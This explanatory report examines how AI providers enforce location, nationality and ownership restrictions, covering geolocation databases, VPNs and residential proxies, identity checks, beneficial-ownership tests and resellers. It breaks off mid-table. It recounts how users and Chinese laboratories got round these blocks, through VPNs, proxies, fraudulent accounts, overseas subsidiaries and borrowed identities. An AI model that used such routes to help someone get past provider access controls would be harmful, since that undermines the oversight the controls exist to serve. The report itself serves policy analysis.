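Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. For business customers it also considers ownership. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says it offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that using its services from an unsupported country, or offering them to others there, can lead to suspension. Google's list of supported regions for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tools for developers, leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. But it includes Venezuela, one of the countries whose military intelligence services Lutnick's letter was supposed to keep away from Claude. A provider therefore can't substitute its own list for the one in a particular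 legal order.

The definition of "location" also varies between products. For Colab, its service for running code on rented machines, Google applied the restriction based on the machine's location, not the user's. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its Azure cloud, used the country of the customer's billing account. If a German consultant visiting Shanghai runs software on a server in Ohio and pays through a Munich account, the consultant is in China by Anthropic's test for Claude.ai, in the United States by Google's test for Colab, and in Germany by Microsoft's.

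### The signals a provider can use

No signal shows directly where a person is sitting. A provider combines several, each of which fits some honest users badly.

| Signal | What it shows | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (IP) address | Roughly where the connection reaches the public internet | The traffic passes through a relay, or the database is wrong |
| Type of network | Whether the connection comes from a home, a phone network or a data centre | Company networks and customers' own servers also use data centres |
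| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People keep numbers after moving, and others buy foreign ones |
| Payment card | The country of the issuing bank | Students and migrants keep cards from home |
| Billing address | Where the customer tells the bank and the provider to send bills | The customer has moved or works elsewhere |
| Consistency over time | Whether the other signals agree from month to month | Travellers resemble evaders |

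Researchers have measured the errors of the first signal in detail, but providers seem to publish little about the other signals they use. Anthropic has told customers with declined cards to make sure their billing address matches the card's country of origin. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. A Chinese student in Boston who has only a Chinese bank card would therefore be blocked, despite meeting the rule on physical location.

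A provider also has to decide how often to check a user's location. The crypto exchange Kraken tried to stop people in sanctioned countries from opening accounts but did not block later transactions by internet address. In 2022 it agreed to pay the US Treasury about $362,000 over 826 transactions for users who appeared to be in Iran. Checking at every login addresses this problem but also blocks travellers. OpenAI tells customers that they may be unable to log in while visiting an unsupported country. They may still see the error after returning home, until they clear their browser's stored data.

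### How accurate the address lookup is

Every device on the internet communicates through a numerical address. A few companies sell databases that match these addresses to places. They compile the databases from registration records, routing data and measured network delays, and usually assign one location to a block of neighbouring addresses.

IP geolocation databases nearly always identify the right country for users who are not hiding their location. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using devices with operator-reported positions and schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country. The databases were much less accurate within a country, with a median error of 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed connections and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile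 networks, where subscribers spread over a large area share equipment and address blocks.

An error of 200 kilometres can place a user in the wrong country in Detroit, which is across the river from Canada, but not in the middle of Texas. Many of the wrong-country cases that Nabi and colleagues found were confusions between neighbours, such as Germany and France. That mistake would not affect a ban on China, but a rule that admits only users in the United States depends on locating people correctly along the whole US border. For satellite connections, two databases placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, so an American-only service relying on either would have admitted them.

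In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) used signal delays to test a much larger set of addresses. A signal in optical fibre travels about 204 kilometres per millisecond. If a measuring device in Frankfurt sends a signal and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the other machine must be within about 204 kilometres, so a database that places it in Shanghai is wrong. On June 30, 2026, the country estimates of four databases were compatible with the measured delays for 94 to 99 per cent of addresses in the older format, IPv4, and 81 to 89 per cent in the newer format, IPv6.

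These figures can overstate the databases' accuracy, because an estimate can be compatible with the delays and still be wrong. But the sample also contains many routers and servers that customers don't use as their own devices, which makes the databases look less accurate than they would be for customers. The sample used by Nabi and colleagues is closer to a provider's real customers, though they removed addresses that appeared in several places, which excluded many shared connections and VPNs. Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo, the database company that came first in their comparison.

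City-level estimates are less reliable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested location databases on servers that network operators open to the public for diagnosing connections, and the most accurate database placed 78.3 per cent of the servers in the right city. Excluding only part of a country, as US sanctions on Crimea require, is therefore harder for a provider than excluding a whole country.

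### VPNs and their lawful users

All these tests examine the machine at the end of the connection, which may not be the user's. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another server, which passes it on, so the AI provider sees that server's address instead of the user's. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) criticises most geolocation research for pursuing accuracy while neglecting people with a motive to cheat. A user can defeat a database lookup with a VPN, and can also falsify the location their own device reports, because they control the device.

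A provider can buy or compile lists of VPN servers' IP addresses and block them all. Many of these servers are in data centres, and few people browse from there, so a data-centre address is a useful warning sign for a chat website. It is a poor one for API traffic, because a business that builds on a model normally sends its requests from a rented server in a data centre. The address then shows where the server is but gives no information about the employees or customers whose questions it forwards.

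Blocking VPNs also shuts out people who use them for ordinary reasons. *All of them claim to be the best* (2022) traces the technology to a system for private business communication that Microsoft developed in 1996. Employers still send remote staff's traffic through company VPNs. Other customers want to hide their browsing from their internet provider or protect themselves on hotel Wi-Fi. Because many subscribers share one VPN address, blocking that address to stop one evader also blocks everyone else who uses it.

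Even an honest VPN user may not know which country their traffic exits from. The same work cites an earlier investigation of 2,269 VPN servers, at least a third of which were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third probably were not. A customer in Ohio who selects a server in a supported country could therefore appear to connect from a different country.

More technical detection methods also have limits. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) tested whether traffic patterns reveal a VPN, but it did so from inside an internet provider's network, which the VPN tunnel passes through. An AI company receives only the traffic that comes out of the tunnel. It could instead estimate a user's distance from the delay in their replies, but *Internet Location Verification* notes that users can manipulate delays too.

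### Relays in people's homes

Residential proxies send traffic through home or mobile connections instead of data centres. According to *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), these networks tend to be much larger and more widely spread than VPNs. A list of data-centre addresses does not identify this traffic, which looks to the provider as if it comes from a household in a supported country.

*Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent requests to their own server through Bright Data, a commercial proxy company, choosing the country and network each time. They then looked up the addresses in a database from MaxMind, a leading geolocation company. Of 2,319 requests, all but five matched both the country and the network that Bright Data claimed. This reassured the researchers, who needed realistic local connections, but it also means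 that a foreign user could appear local to a provider by connecting through such a proxy. A more accurate database would not help the provider, because MaxMind's already identified the proxy's location and network correctly in nearly every case.

Blocking a home IP address can also harm uninvolved people. The household may not know that its connection carries someone else's traffic, and if the internet company later reassigns the address, the block affects a different household.

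Providers therefore look for links between accounts. In its account of distillation attacks, Anthropic says it traced one campaign partly through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Such signs work well against an organisation that runs hundreds of accounts, but they do little to identify one person in Moscow who pays for one subscription and asks ordinary questions.

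### How many flagged users are innocent

The following illustration uses invented figures. A service has 100 million users, and 1 per cent of them are evading a location block. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the evaders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Not evading | 1,980,000 | 97,020,000 | 99,000,000 |
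| Total | 2,880,000 | 97,120,000 | 100,000,000 |

About 69 per cent of the flagged users (1.98 million of 2.88 million) are innocent. Catching every evader would lower this share only to about 66 per cent. Reducing the false-flag rate would lower it far more. The company would have to cut that rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to bring the innocent share down to 10 per cent.

Whether 2 per cent is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Asking 1.98 million innocent people for a second piece of evidence, such as an identity document, is a nuisance, but closing their accounts without explanation would be a serious failure, especially if their work depended on the model.

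Anthropic's published figures on bans are not enough to calculate its error rate. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, which is 10.6 per cent of the appeals and 0.4 per cent of the bans. But many wrongly banned users never appeal, some rightly banned users appeal with a false story, and the totals cover every kind of violation, not only location. Still, the 42,000 reversals show that Anthropic does ban some users wrongly.

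### OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI restricted access by country from the start, but scientists in China used ChatGPT anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, note that opening an early account required both an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of old scientific abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words such as "delve". By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of new preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access.

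China might have had more demand because its scientists often write in a second language, so Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no sign that the restrictions reduced use. The gap also appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, China's first major legal alternative, opened to the general public in late August 2023.

The evidence is indirect because the classifier detects vocabulary, not account use. Scientists who need to publish in English may also try harder than most people to get around a block. The study cites research on digital piracy that suggests a ban can discourage casual users even when it fails against professionals, and it can't rule out such an effect on the general public. It does show that requiring two signals at sign-up was not enough to keep out a motivated group.

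Developers in China could build tools on OpenAI's API even though the ChatGPT app was unavailable there, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block this access, and Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives July 9 as the start date for the block. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that two Chinese competitors, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, immediately invited the affected developers to switch to their models.

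The warnings also reached at least one developer who was trying to comply. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* reports that OpenAI's support team attributed some of this developer's traffic to China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was a small program that accounted for about 5 per cent of the traffic and ran on Cloudflare, a company whose servers around the world relay traffic for other websites. The developer used several API keys and could not tell which one had caused the problem.

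None of these reports measured how much Chinese traffic the July block stopped. The block presumably ended the easiest route, a direct connection from a server in China. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* notes that users there already relied on VPNs and third-party apps, and that developers used proxies and servers abroad. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found that China itself blocked ChatGPT, but not Claude or Gemini. ChatGPT users in China therefore already needed a way around the Chinese filter, and a foreign relay would also get them past OpenAI's location check.

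### Continued use from blocked countries in 2026

The best-documented recent evasion was an organised effort that Anthropic alleged in February 2026. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude despite its regional restrictions. These figures are Anthropic's own and cover only the activity it detected. In July, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds VPNs to the alleged methods. Anthropic responded by expanding detection and closing accounts.

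Stricter enforcement does have an effect. In October, Черкесова reported in *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* that users in Russia and Hong Kong had lost access even through VPNs. Yet the same month, 袁 described a user who had three working Claude accounts even though their computer was set to Chinese and Shanghai time and their stored Claude profile placed them in mainland China. If the story is true, Anthropic either missed these signals or gave them little weight. Giving little weight to language and time zone could be reasonable, because a Chinese speaker in Vancouver may not have changed the settings on an old laptop.

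Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Claude's business comes from blocked countries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 puts this at roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion and believes that Chinese users contributed a considerable part. But the estimate covers all violations, so it gives only an upper limit on revenue from the location evaders Anthropic has identified. It also implies that enforcement costs the company money, as Anthropic warned investors.

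These cases are discouraging for a ban meant to stop distillation or military use. A location block makes access harder, which is more likely to deter a student in Tehran who wants help with an essay than a rival laboratory or intelligence service with a budget and a strong reason to get around it.

### Foreigners inside the country

More accurate location detection would not have let Anthropic comply with the June order, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even if Anthropic had known exactly where every user was and cut off everyone abroad that evening, it would still have been serving foreign users in the country, such as engineers on work visas and foreign students on US campuses.

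A Canadian living in Seattle on a visa can have the same internet connection, billing address and American bank as a US citizen in the same house, so none of the signals above separates the two. A foreign phone number or a Chinese-language browser is not a reliable clue either, because many naturalised citizens and green-card holders have both. To tell the housemates apart, the provider has to ask about citizenship and immigration status.

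## Checking a customer's identity, nationality and ownership

Banks must establish who their customers are before opening an account, and some AI companies now do the same for part of their business. This is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A provider could use one to ask both of the Seattle housemates for an identity document, but it would learn their nationalities only if they happened to show documents that state them.

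### The steps of an identity check

AI companies usually hire a specialist for this work, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona. The customer first photographs a document with a phone. Software then reads the printed text and, on a passport, the two lines of coded characters at the bottom of the photo page. Those lines include check digits calculated from the document number and dates, so the software can easily detect a forgery that changes a birth date but not its check digit.

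The next step is to check whether the document is genuine. Software compares its layout, typefaces and security features with a template for that type of document and looks for signs of editing. Many passports also have a chip holding the owner's details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature. This is stronger proof than a photograph of the page, because a forger can't reproduce the signature without the government's secret key.

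The customer then takes a selfie, and software compares the face with the portrait on the document. A liveness test looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, a more skilled attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a synthetic video straight into the app.

After that, the vendor can compare the customer's name, birth date and address with commercial records and sanctions lists. A private company has no similar way to look up a customer's immigration status. The US government's SAVE system lets public agencies check a person's status, and its E-Verify system lets employers check new hires, but companies can't use either one to check their customers.

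Finally, the AI company decides whether to admit the customer, and may apply its own rules in addition to the vendor's result. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme described passing Persona's check but still being refused. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the same person instantly. Support staff could not tell the applicant what was wrong.

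A single check also goes out of date. People naturalise, lose residence rights or hand their accounts to someone else, so a provider that restricts access by status has to repeat the check from time to time.

### What each document proves

For a rule based on the US definition of a "foreign person", the choice of document can decide the result.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
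| US passport | US citizenship | Nothing that matters under the EAR |
| Foreign passport | One foreign citizenship | Whether the holder is also a US citizen, green-card holder, refugee or asylee |
| US driving licence | Name, birth date and address | Citizenship and, usually, immigration status |
| Green card | US permanent residence | Whether the holder has since lost that status |
| US work-permit card | Permission to work, with a code for the reason | Whether the holder has since gained a different status |

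A few US states issue "enhanced" driving licences that show citizenship, but most Americans carry an ordinary one. Reading the codes on work permits takes training. For example, a person with code A05 has received asylum and is not a foreign person under the EAR, but a person with code C08 has an asylum claim still pending and is a foreign person.

A foreign passport alone therefore never proves that someone is a foreign person. The Chinese engineer with a green card would fail a check if she showed her passport and pass if she showed the card. People also cannot produce a document certifying that they have no other nationality. In practice, a provider enforcing such a rule would have to treat every customer as foreign until the customer proved otherwise.

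That burden would fall on many Americans too. Only about half of Americans have a valid passport. The rest could send a birth certificate, but it has no photograph, so the provider would have to match it to a driving licence, which may show a different name if the person changed theirs on marriage. Permanent residents keep their status when their green card expires, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents.

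A ban on one named nationality creates the opposite problem, because a dual national can show the other passport. China does not recognise dual nationality, but some people hold both Chinese and Canadian passports and could show only the Canadian one. Under the EAR, which goes by most recent citizenship or residency, treating such a person as Canadian might be correct. Under a rule that counts every citizenship, as ITAR does, the provider would have admitted someone it should have refused, even though the document and face checks worked correctly.

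### What the labs check now

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI also reserves some features and models for verified customers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes how this scheme began for businesses that use the API.

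OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a person to provide a physical ID from a supported country and, if asked, a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Businesses may have to supply their registered name, address, tax or registration number and official documents.

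The supported-country rule depends on which country issued the identity document, not on whether the holder is a foreign person under US law. Two Chinese citizens working in Boston on work visas are both foreign persons, but one with a Massachusetts driving licence can satisfy the rule, while one with only a Chinese passport can't.

OpenAI makes stricter checks for Daybreak, its programme for giving security professionals models that refuse less of their work. According to OpenAI, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check. Companies go through a separate review. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the application form in Japanese, requires a company to promise to give access only to its own staff with a legitimate need. An ID check follows after the company submits the form. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists other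 factors in the decision, including the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Anthropic asks for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a live selfie, "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It accepts documents from most countries. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* reports that Anthropic said only a small subset of accounts, flagged as suspicious or possibly fraudulent, would face the check. Anthropic also said the policy was unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

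Access to the Mythos models requires more. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes, one for life scientists and one for cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides the second into three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. They must pass an identity or business check and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
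- Red Team Access, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, also requires background checks on staff and evidence of professional experience. It covers up to 75 users, and the target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers up to 25 users who test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time.

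Google's ordinary checks mainly concern payment. Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* says that in rare cases, after suspicious activity, the company asks for photo ID to confirm that the customer owns the payment method. For its most capable cybersecurity models, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* provides for background checks on an applicant organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Members may give access only to internal security teams and must track what those employees do.

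| Programme | Who goes through a check | Purpose | Does the company ask for nationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI verification | Selected users and businesses | Eligibility, access to some models | No, but the ID must come from a supported country |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Individual applicants, or the company and its representative | Security work | No published question |
| Anthropic verification | Flagged accounts and some uses | Preventing abuse, legal compliance | No published question |
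| Anthropic cyber programme | Individual or organisation, with staff background checks in higher tiers | Security work, including Mythos | No published question |
| Google Cloud billing | Suspicious accounts | Ownership of the payment method | No published question |
| Google Fairwind | The organisation | Early access for defenders | No published question |

Nationality appears on many of the documents that customers send. If a Claude user submits a passport, Persona holds an image showing their nationality, but it has no such record for a user who submits a driving licence. Anthropic can view these files when it needs to, for example during an appeal. But they are a poor basis for deciding overnight whom to cut off, because only some show citizenship and most customers have never sent a document. The programmes were built to keep out criminals and admit useful defenders, regardless of nationality.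 Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

### Who owns the customer

Restrictions on foreign companies depend on where a company is registered and who controls it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped relying on registration alone. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that an unsupported jurisdiction, such as China, can control through ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can force a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers abroad would prefer.

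The word "indirectly" is difficult to apply because indirect ownership can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 per cent of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company 36 per cent of the Singapore firm, well under the limit. Yet it has a majority in the holding company, which has a majority in the Singapore firm, so it can probably control both. The US Treasury looks for a majority at each step, rather than multiplying the stakes, when it applies sanctions to companies owned by sanctioned persons. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but its wider wording about control would let Anthropic refuse the Singapore firm under either one.

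A joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a German one falls outside Anthropic's percentage test, which requires more than 50 per cent Chinese ownership. BIS's suspended ownership rule, which applies from 50 per cent upwards, would cover the venture if the Chinese partner were on one of the agency's lists. A Singapore firm owned entirely by one Chinese citizen, with no Chinese company involved, also falls outside Anthropic's percentage test. Whether the rule on control covers that firm is a matter of judgement.

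To apply any of these tests, a provider needs to know who owns the customer. Anthropic's business verification asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, which at best let it find the company in an official register. Many registers list only direct shareholders. Singapore keeps a separate register of the people who ultimately control companies, but the public can't search it. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to such registers in 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners in 2025. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get round controls and acquire US technology.

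A provider can ask the customer directly who owns it. A Google Cloud guide for Marketplace customers says verification may include a list of executives and "ultimate beneficial owners", the people at the top of the ownership chain. Banks must ask most business customers for similar information, and US rules require them to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one person who runs it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal by the Treasury's financial-crime bureau that would change how often banks collect this information and also addresses immigration status.

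Even a bank's file might not show Anthropic where a customer's parent company is headquartered, because banks look for the individuals behind a customer. A large listed Chinese company may have no individual shareholder with 25 per cent. The bank would then record only the person who runs the company's Singapore subsidiary, who might be Singaporean.

In its November 2026 chip rule, BIS dealt with the same uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but qualifying customers with a US-headquartered parent are exempt. To use the exemption, an exporter has to confirm that the customer has an American parent rather than rule out any hidden Chinese parent. An AI provider could adopt a similar rule, but it would turn away many ordinary Singaporean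 businesses.

### How often the checks go wrong

Identity checks often reject genuine users. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. One system wrongly rejected 10.5 per cent of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, at fairly even rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. These figures describe particular products at one time. Customers who fail can often try again, so the share who never get through should be lower than these rejection rates.

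Glare, blur, worn documents and failed liveness tests presumably cause many failed identity checks. Face comparison is probably not the main cause, since the best algorithms wrongly reject well under 1 per cent of good-quality photographs in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Foreign documents can cause further failures. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, CHENCHAOHSUN reported losing access to OpenAI's verification after the software misread the language of a document. OpenAI allowed no second attempt at the time.

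Wrong acceptances are harder to measure because successful impostors do not report them. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms mistook one person for another 10 to 100 times more often with Asian or African American faces than with white faces. The overall rates were low, but such errors help anyone who borrows a lookalike's document.

Human checkers are not a reliable backup for catching impostors. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport staff compare photographs with people in person. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else. These photos were deliberately chosen lookalikes, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate for random impostors, but people who borrow a passport also choose one with a similar face.

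AI has made forged documents cheaper. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a service that sold realistic pictures of identity documents for $15 and claimed to make them with neural networks. A reporter used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested leading forgery detectors from academic research on invented identity cards. Photographs of the printed cards served as genuine documents, and digital copies altered with AI tools served as forgeries. When calibrated to reject 10 per cent of genuine cards, the detectors missed close to half of the forgeries.

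Commercial systems have private data and combine several tests, so they may well do better. Image generators have also improved since. Reading the passport chip would defeat this kind of forgery, but it would exclude people whose document has no chip. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions reading the chip in its instructions.

The hardest case is a real person verifying an account for someone else. For example, a user in Moscow could pay an American to verify an account and then take it over. Even a perfect system would approve the account, because the document is genuine, the face matches it and a live person is in front of the camera. OpenAI's limit of one account per person raises the price of this help, because each helper can verify only one account. Asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times would raise the price further for chat accounts, although the helper could stay on call.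 It would be little use for API traffic, which software sends without anyone in front of a camera.

### Checking hundreds of millions of people

The figures in this example are invented, except the first-attempt failure rate, which is close to the 10.5 per cent measured above. In the example, a service asks each of its 300 million users, all of them honest, to prove their identity.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
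|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $1 per check | $300 million |
| Failures | 10 per cent | 30 million people |
| Second attempt | $1 per check, 80 per cent succeed | $30 million, and 6 million people remain |
| Human review | 10 minutes each, at $30 an hour | 1 million hours, or $30 million |
| Final wrongful refusals | 5 per cent of reviews | 300,000 people |

The total is $360 million, which a large AI company could afford, but delay would be a bigger problem. The company would need 12,500 full-time reviewers, already trained on the day an order arrived, to finish the million hours of review within two weeks. With 500 reviewers, the last of the six million people would wait about a year.

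These figures cover identity only. If 100 million of the users were Americans and half had no passport, another 50 million people would have to find a birth certificate or similar evidence, and a person would probably have to read each document.

The same rates are manageable for a small programme. With 20,000 applicants, 400 would need a human review, which would take about 67 hours in total, so two people could finish in a week. This helps to explain why the labs thoroughly check applicants for access to their most dangerous models but hardly check most other customers.

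Even at small scale, mistakes and delays hurt honest customers. OpenAI admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove some individual Daybreak users' access, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Prepmind_AI, in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, described losing access on the day a project was due. A reply in the thread confirmed that Google does not apply prepaid credit while an identity check is pending.

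### The US proposal for cloud providers

The US government came close to requiring KYC from cloud companies. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing power. The proposal grew out of President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer or had substantial control of it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

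A provider would first have had to ask all its customers whether they were foreign. But the test was easier than the one in Lutnick's letter, because the 2021 order counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so the scheme would not have covered a French student in Boston. The proposal also concerned customers who rent machines to run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered someone who only sends questions to a finished model.

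BIS took comments until April 2024 but seems never to have issued a final rule. The reporting duty for AI training rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS (2026) says the chip rule of November 2026 is meant to close the route through data centres in third countries, but the rule does not create a general duty to identify everyone who rents a server.

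### The case for KYC and the objections

Supporters of KYC argue that a provider can't judge a dangerous request without knowing who made it, because a penetration tester and a criminal may both ask for a working exploit. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents identity checks as a clear, objective way to give defenders more capable tools without deciding arbitrarily who deserves them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues for similar checks, modelled on those in banking, on the largest buyers of computing power.

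A verified identity also makes a ban last longer, since the same person can't simply open another account. But OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and depend on other safeguards.

Privacy critics object that identity checks link a person's legal name to everything they ask. People ask chatbots about illness, debts, politics and the law, and some would ask less if their passport were on file. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made this argument against compulsory online age checks, which rely on similar technology. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's announcement made some users fear that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes.

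Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data or use it for marketing, and it does not copy the images to its own systems, but it makes an exception for valid legal demands. A government with the right order could therefore obtain any record of customers' immigration status, including for purposes unrelated to AI. That possibility may deter non-citizens from using the service more than the check itself does.

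Identity documents can still be stolen when an outside company stores them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had accessed government-ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside company that handled customer support. Many users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. A customer can change a stolen password, but not a face or a date of birth. Using Persona reduces the number of companies that hold copies, but one successful attack on it could affect customers of several AI companies.

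Privacy laws also limit the use of face scans to check identity. EU data-protection law gives special protection to facial data used to identify people, and a company that relies on consent has to show that users gave it freely, which is doubtful if users who refuse lose the service. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans and lets individuals sue for $1,000 or more.

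A company that asks about nationality in order to refuse people also risks breaking anti-discrimination law. California's Unruh Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, would therefore be safer obeying a lawful federal order than adopting the same rule voluntarily. If a court later found the order unlawful, their legal position might be difficult. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the federal statute that protects the right to make contracts stops private businesses from refusing non-citizens.

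The case for KYC checks is persuasive for a few thousand people who want a model with its safeguards lowered, because they gain something substantial in return and most can show a professional reason. It is much weaker for several hundred million people who want help with letters and homework. Checking them all would intrude on the privacy of far more people, and a determined adversary could still borrow someone else's identity.

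### Proving one fact and nothing else

Some of the loss of privacy is avoidable. A provider enforcing a nationality rule needs to know only whether a customer qualifies, not the customer's name. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a person prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

With a passport, the customer's phone reads the signed chip and computes a proof that a government has signed a record with the nationality "USA", say, and a future expiry date. The provider checks the proof against the government's public key and learns those two facts, but not the customer's name or passport number.

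A working system called Self does something close to this. According to Biometric Update, it has 8 million users, who scan a passport or identity card with a phone and choose which attributes to disclose, such as proving their age without giving a date of birth. Google Cloud has partnered with Self. CIO Influence describes a plan to screen users of a service for blockchain developers by having them prove through Self that they are not on the US sanctions list.

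Under the American definition of a foreign person, the method works best for citizens with passports. Green cards and many refugees' papers have no comparable signed chip that an ordinary phone can read, so their holders would have to send full documents while citizens kept their privacy. A proof of foreign nationality would be no more conclusive than the passport it came from.

Borrowed passports are also a problem. Unless the system also compares the user's face with the passport photo, the proof shows only that someone had the passport in hand. To stop people from opening many accounts with one passport, the system can derive a code from the passport that is the same every time it is used with a given provider. The provider can then detect repeated use without learning the passport holder's name.

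A provider under threat of penalties might still prefer to keep copies of documents. If BIS asked how a Russian officer got an account, a stored proof would show that the customer had presented a valid American passport, but not whose it was. The government could reassure providers by stating in the order what evidence is enough. It could also issue a signed digital credential confirming that someone is not a foreign person, since its agencies already hold the passport, residence and asylum records.

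## Access through resellers, cloud platforms and other companies' software

Even if an AI provider could perfectly verify the identity of every account holder, it would not know who is using its model, because many accounts belong to companies that pass on other people's requests. Most are ordinary software vendors, but some make their money by selling access to people the provider has blocked.

### One request through four companies

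Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa handles claims for an insurer in Chicago. She clicks "summarise" in a claims program that the insurer rents from a software vendor. The vendor's server adds instructions to the claim file and sends both to a cloud platform where the vendor has an account. The platform passes them to a model such as Claude under the vendor's credentials, and the summary returns by the same route. The employee has no account with the model's developer and may not know which model wrote her summary.

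| Company | What it knows about the employee | Does it know her nationality? | Position under an order like the one in June |
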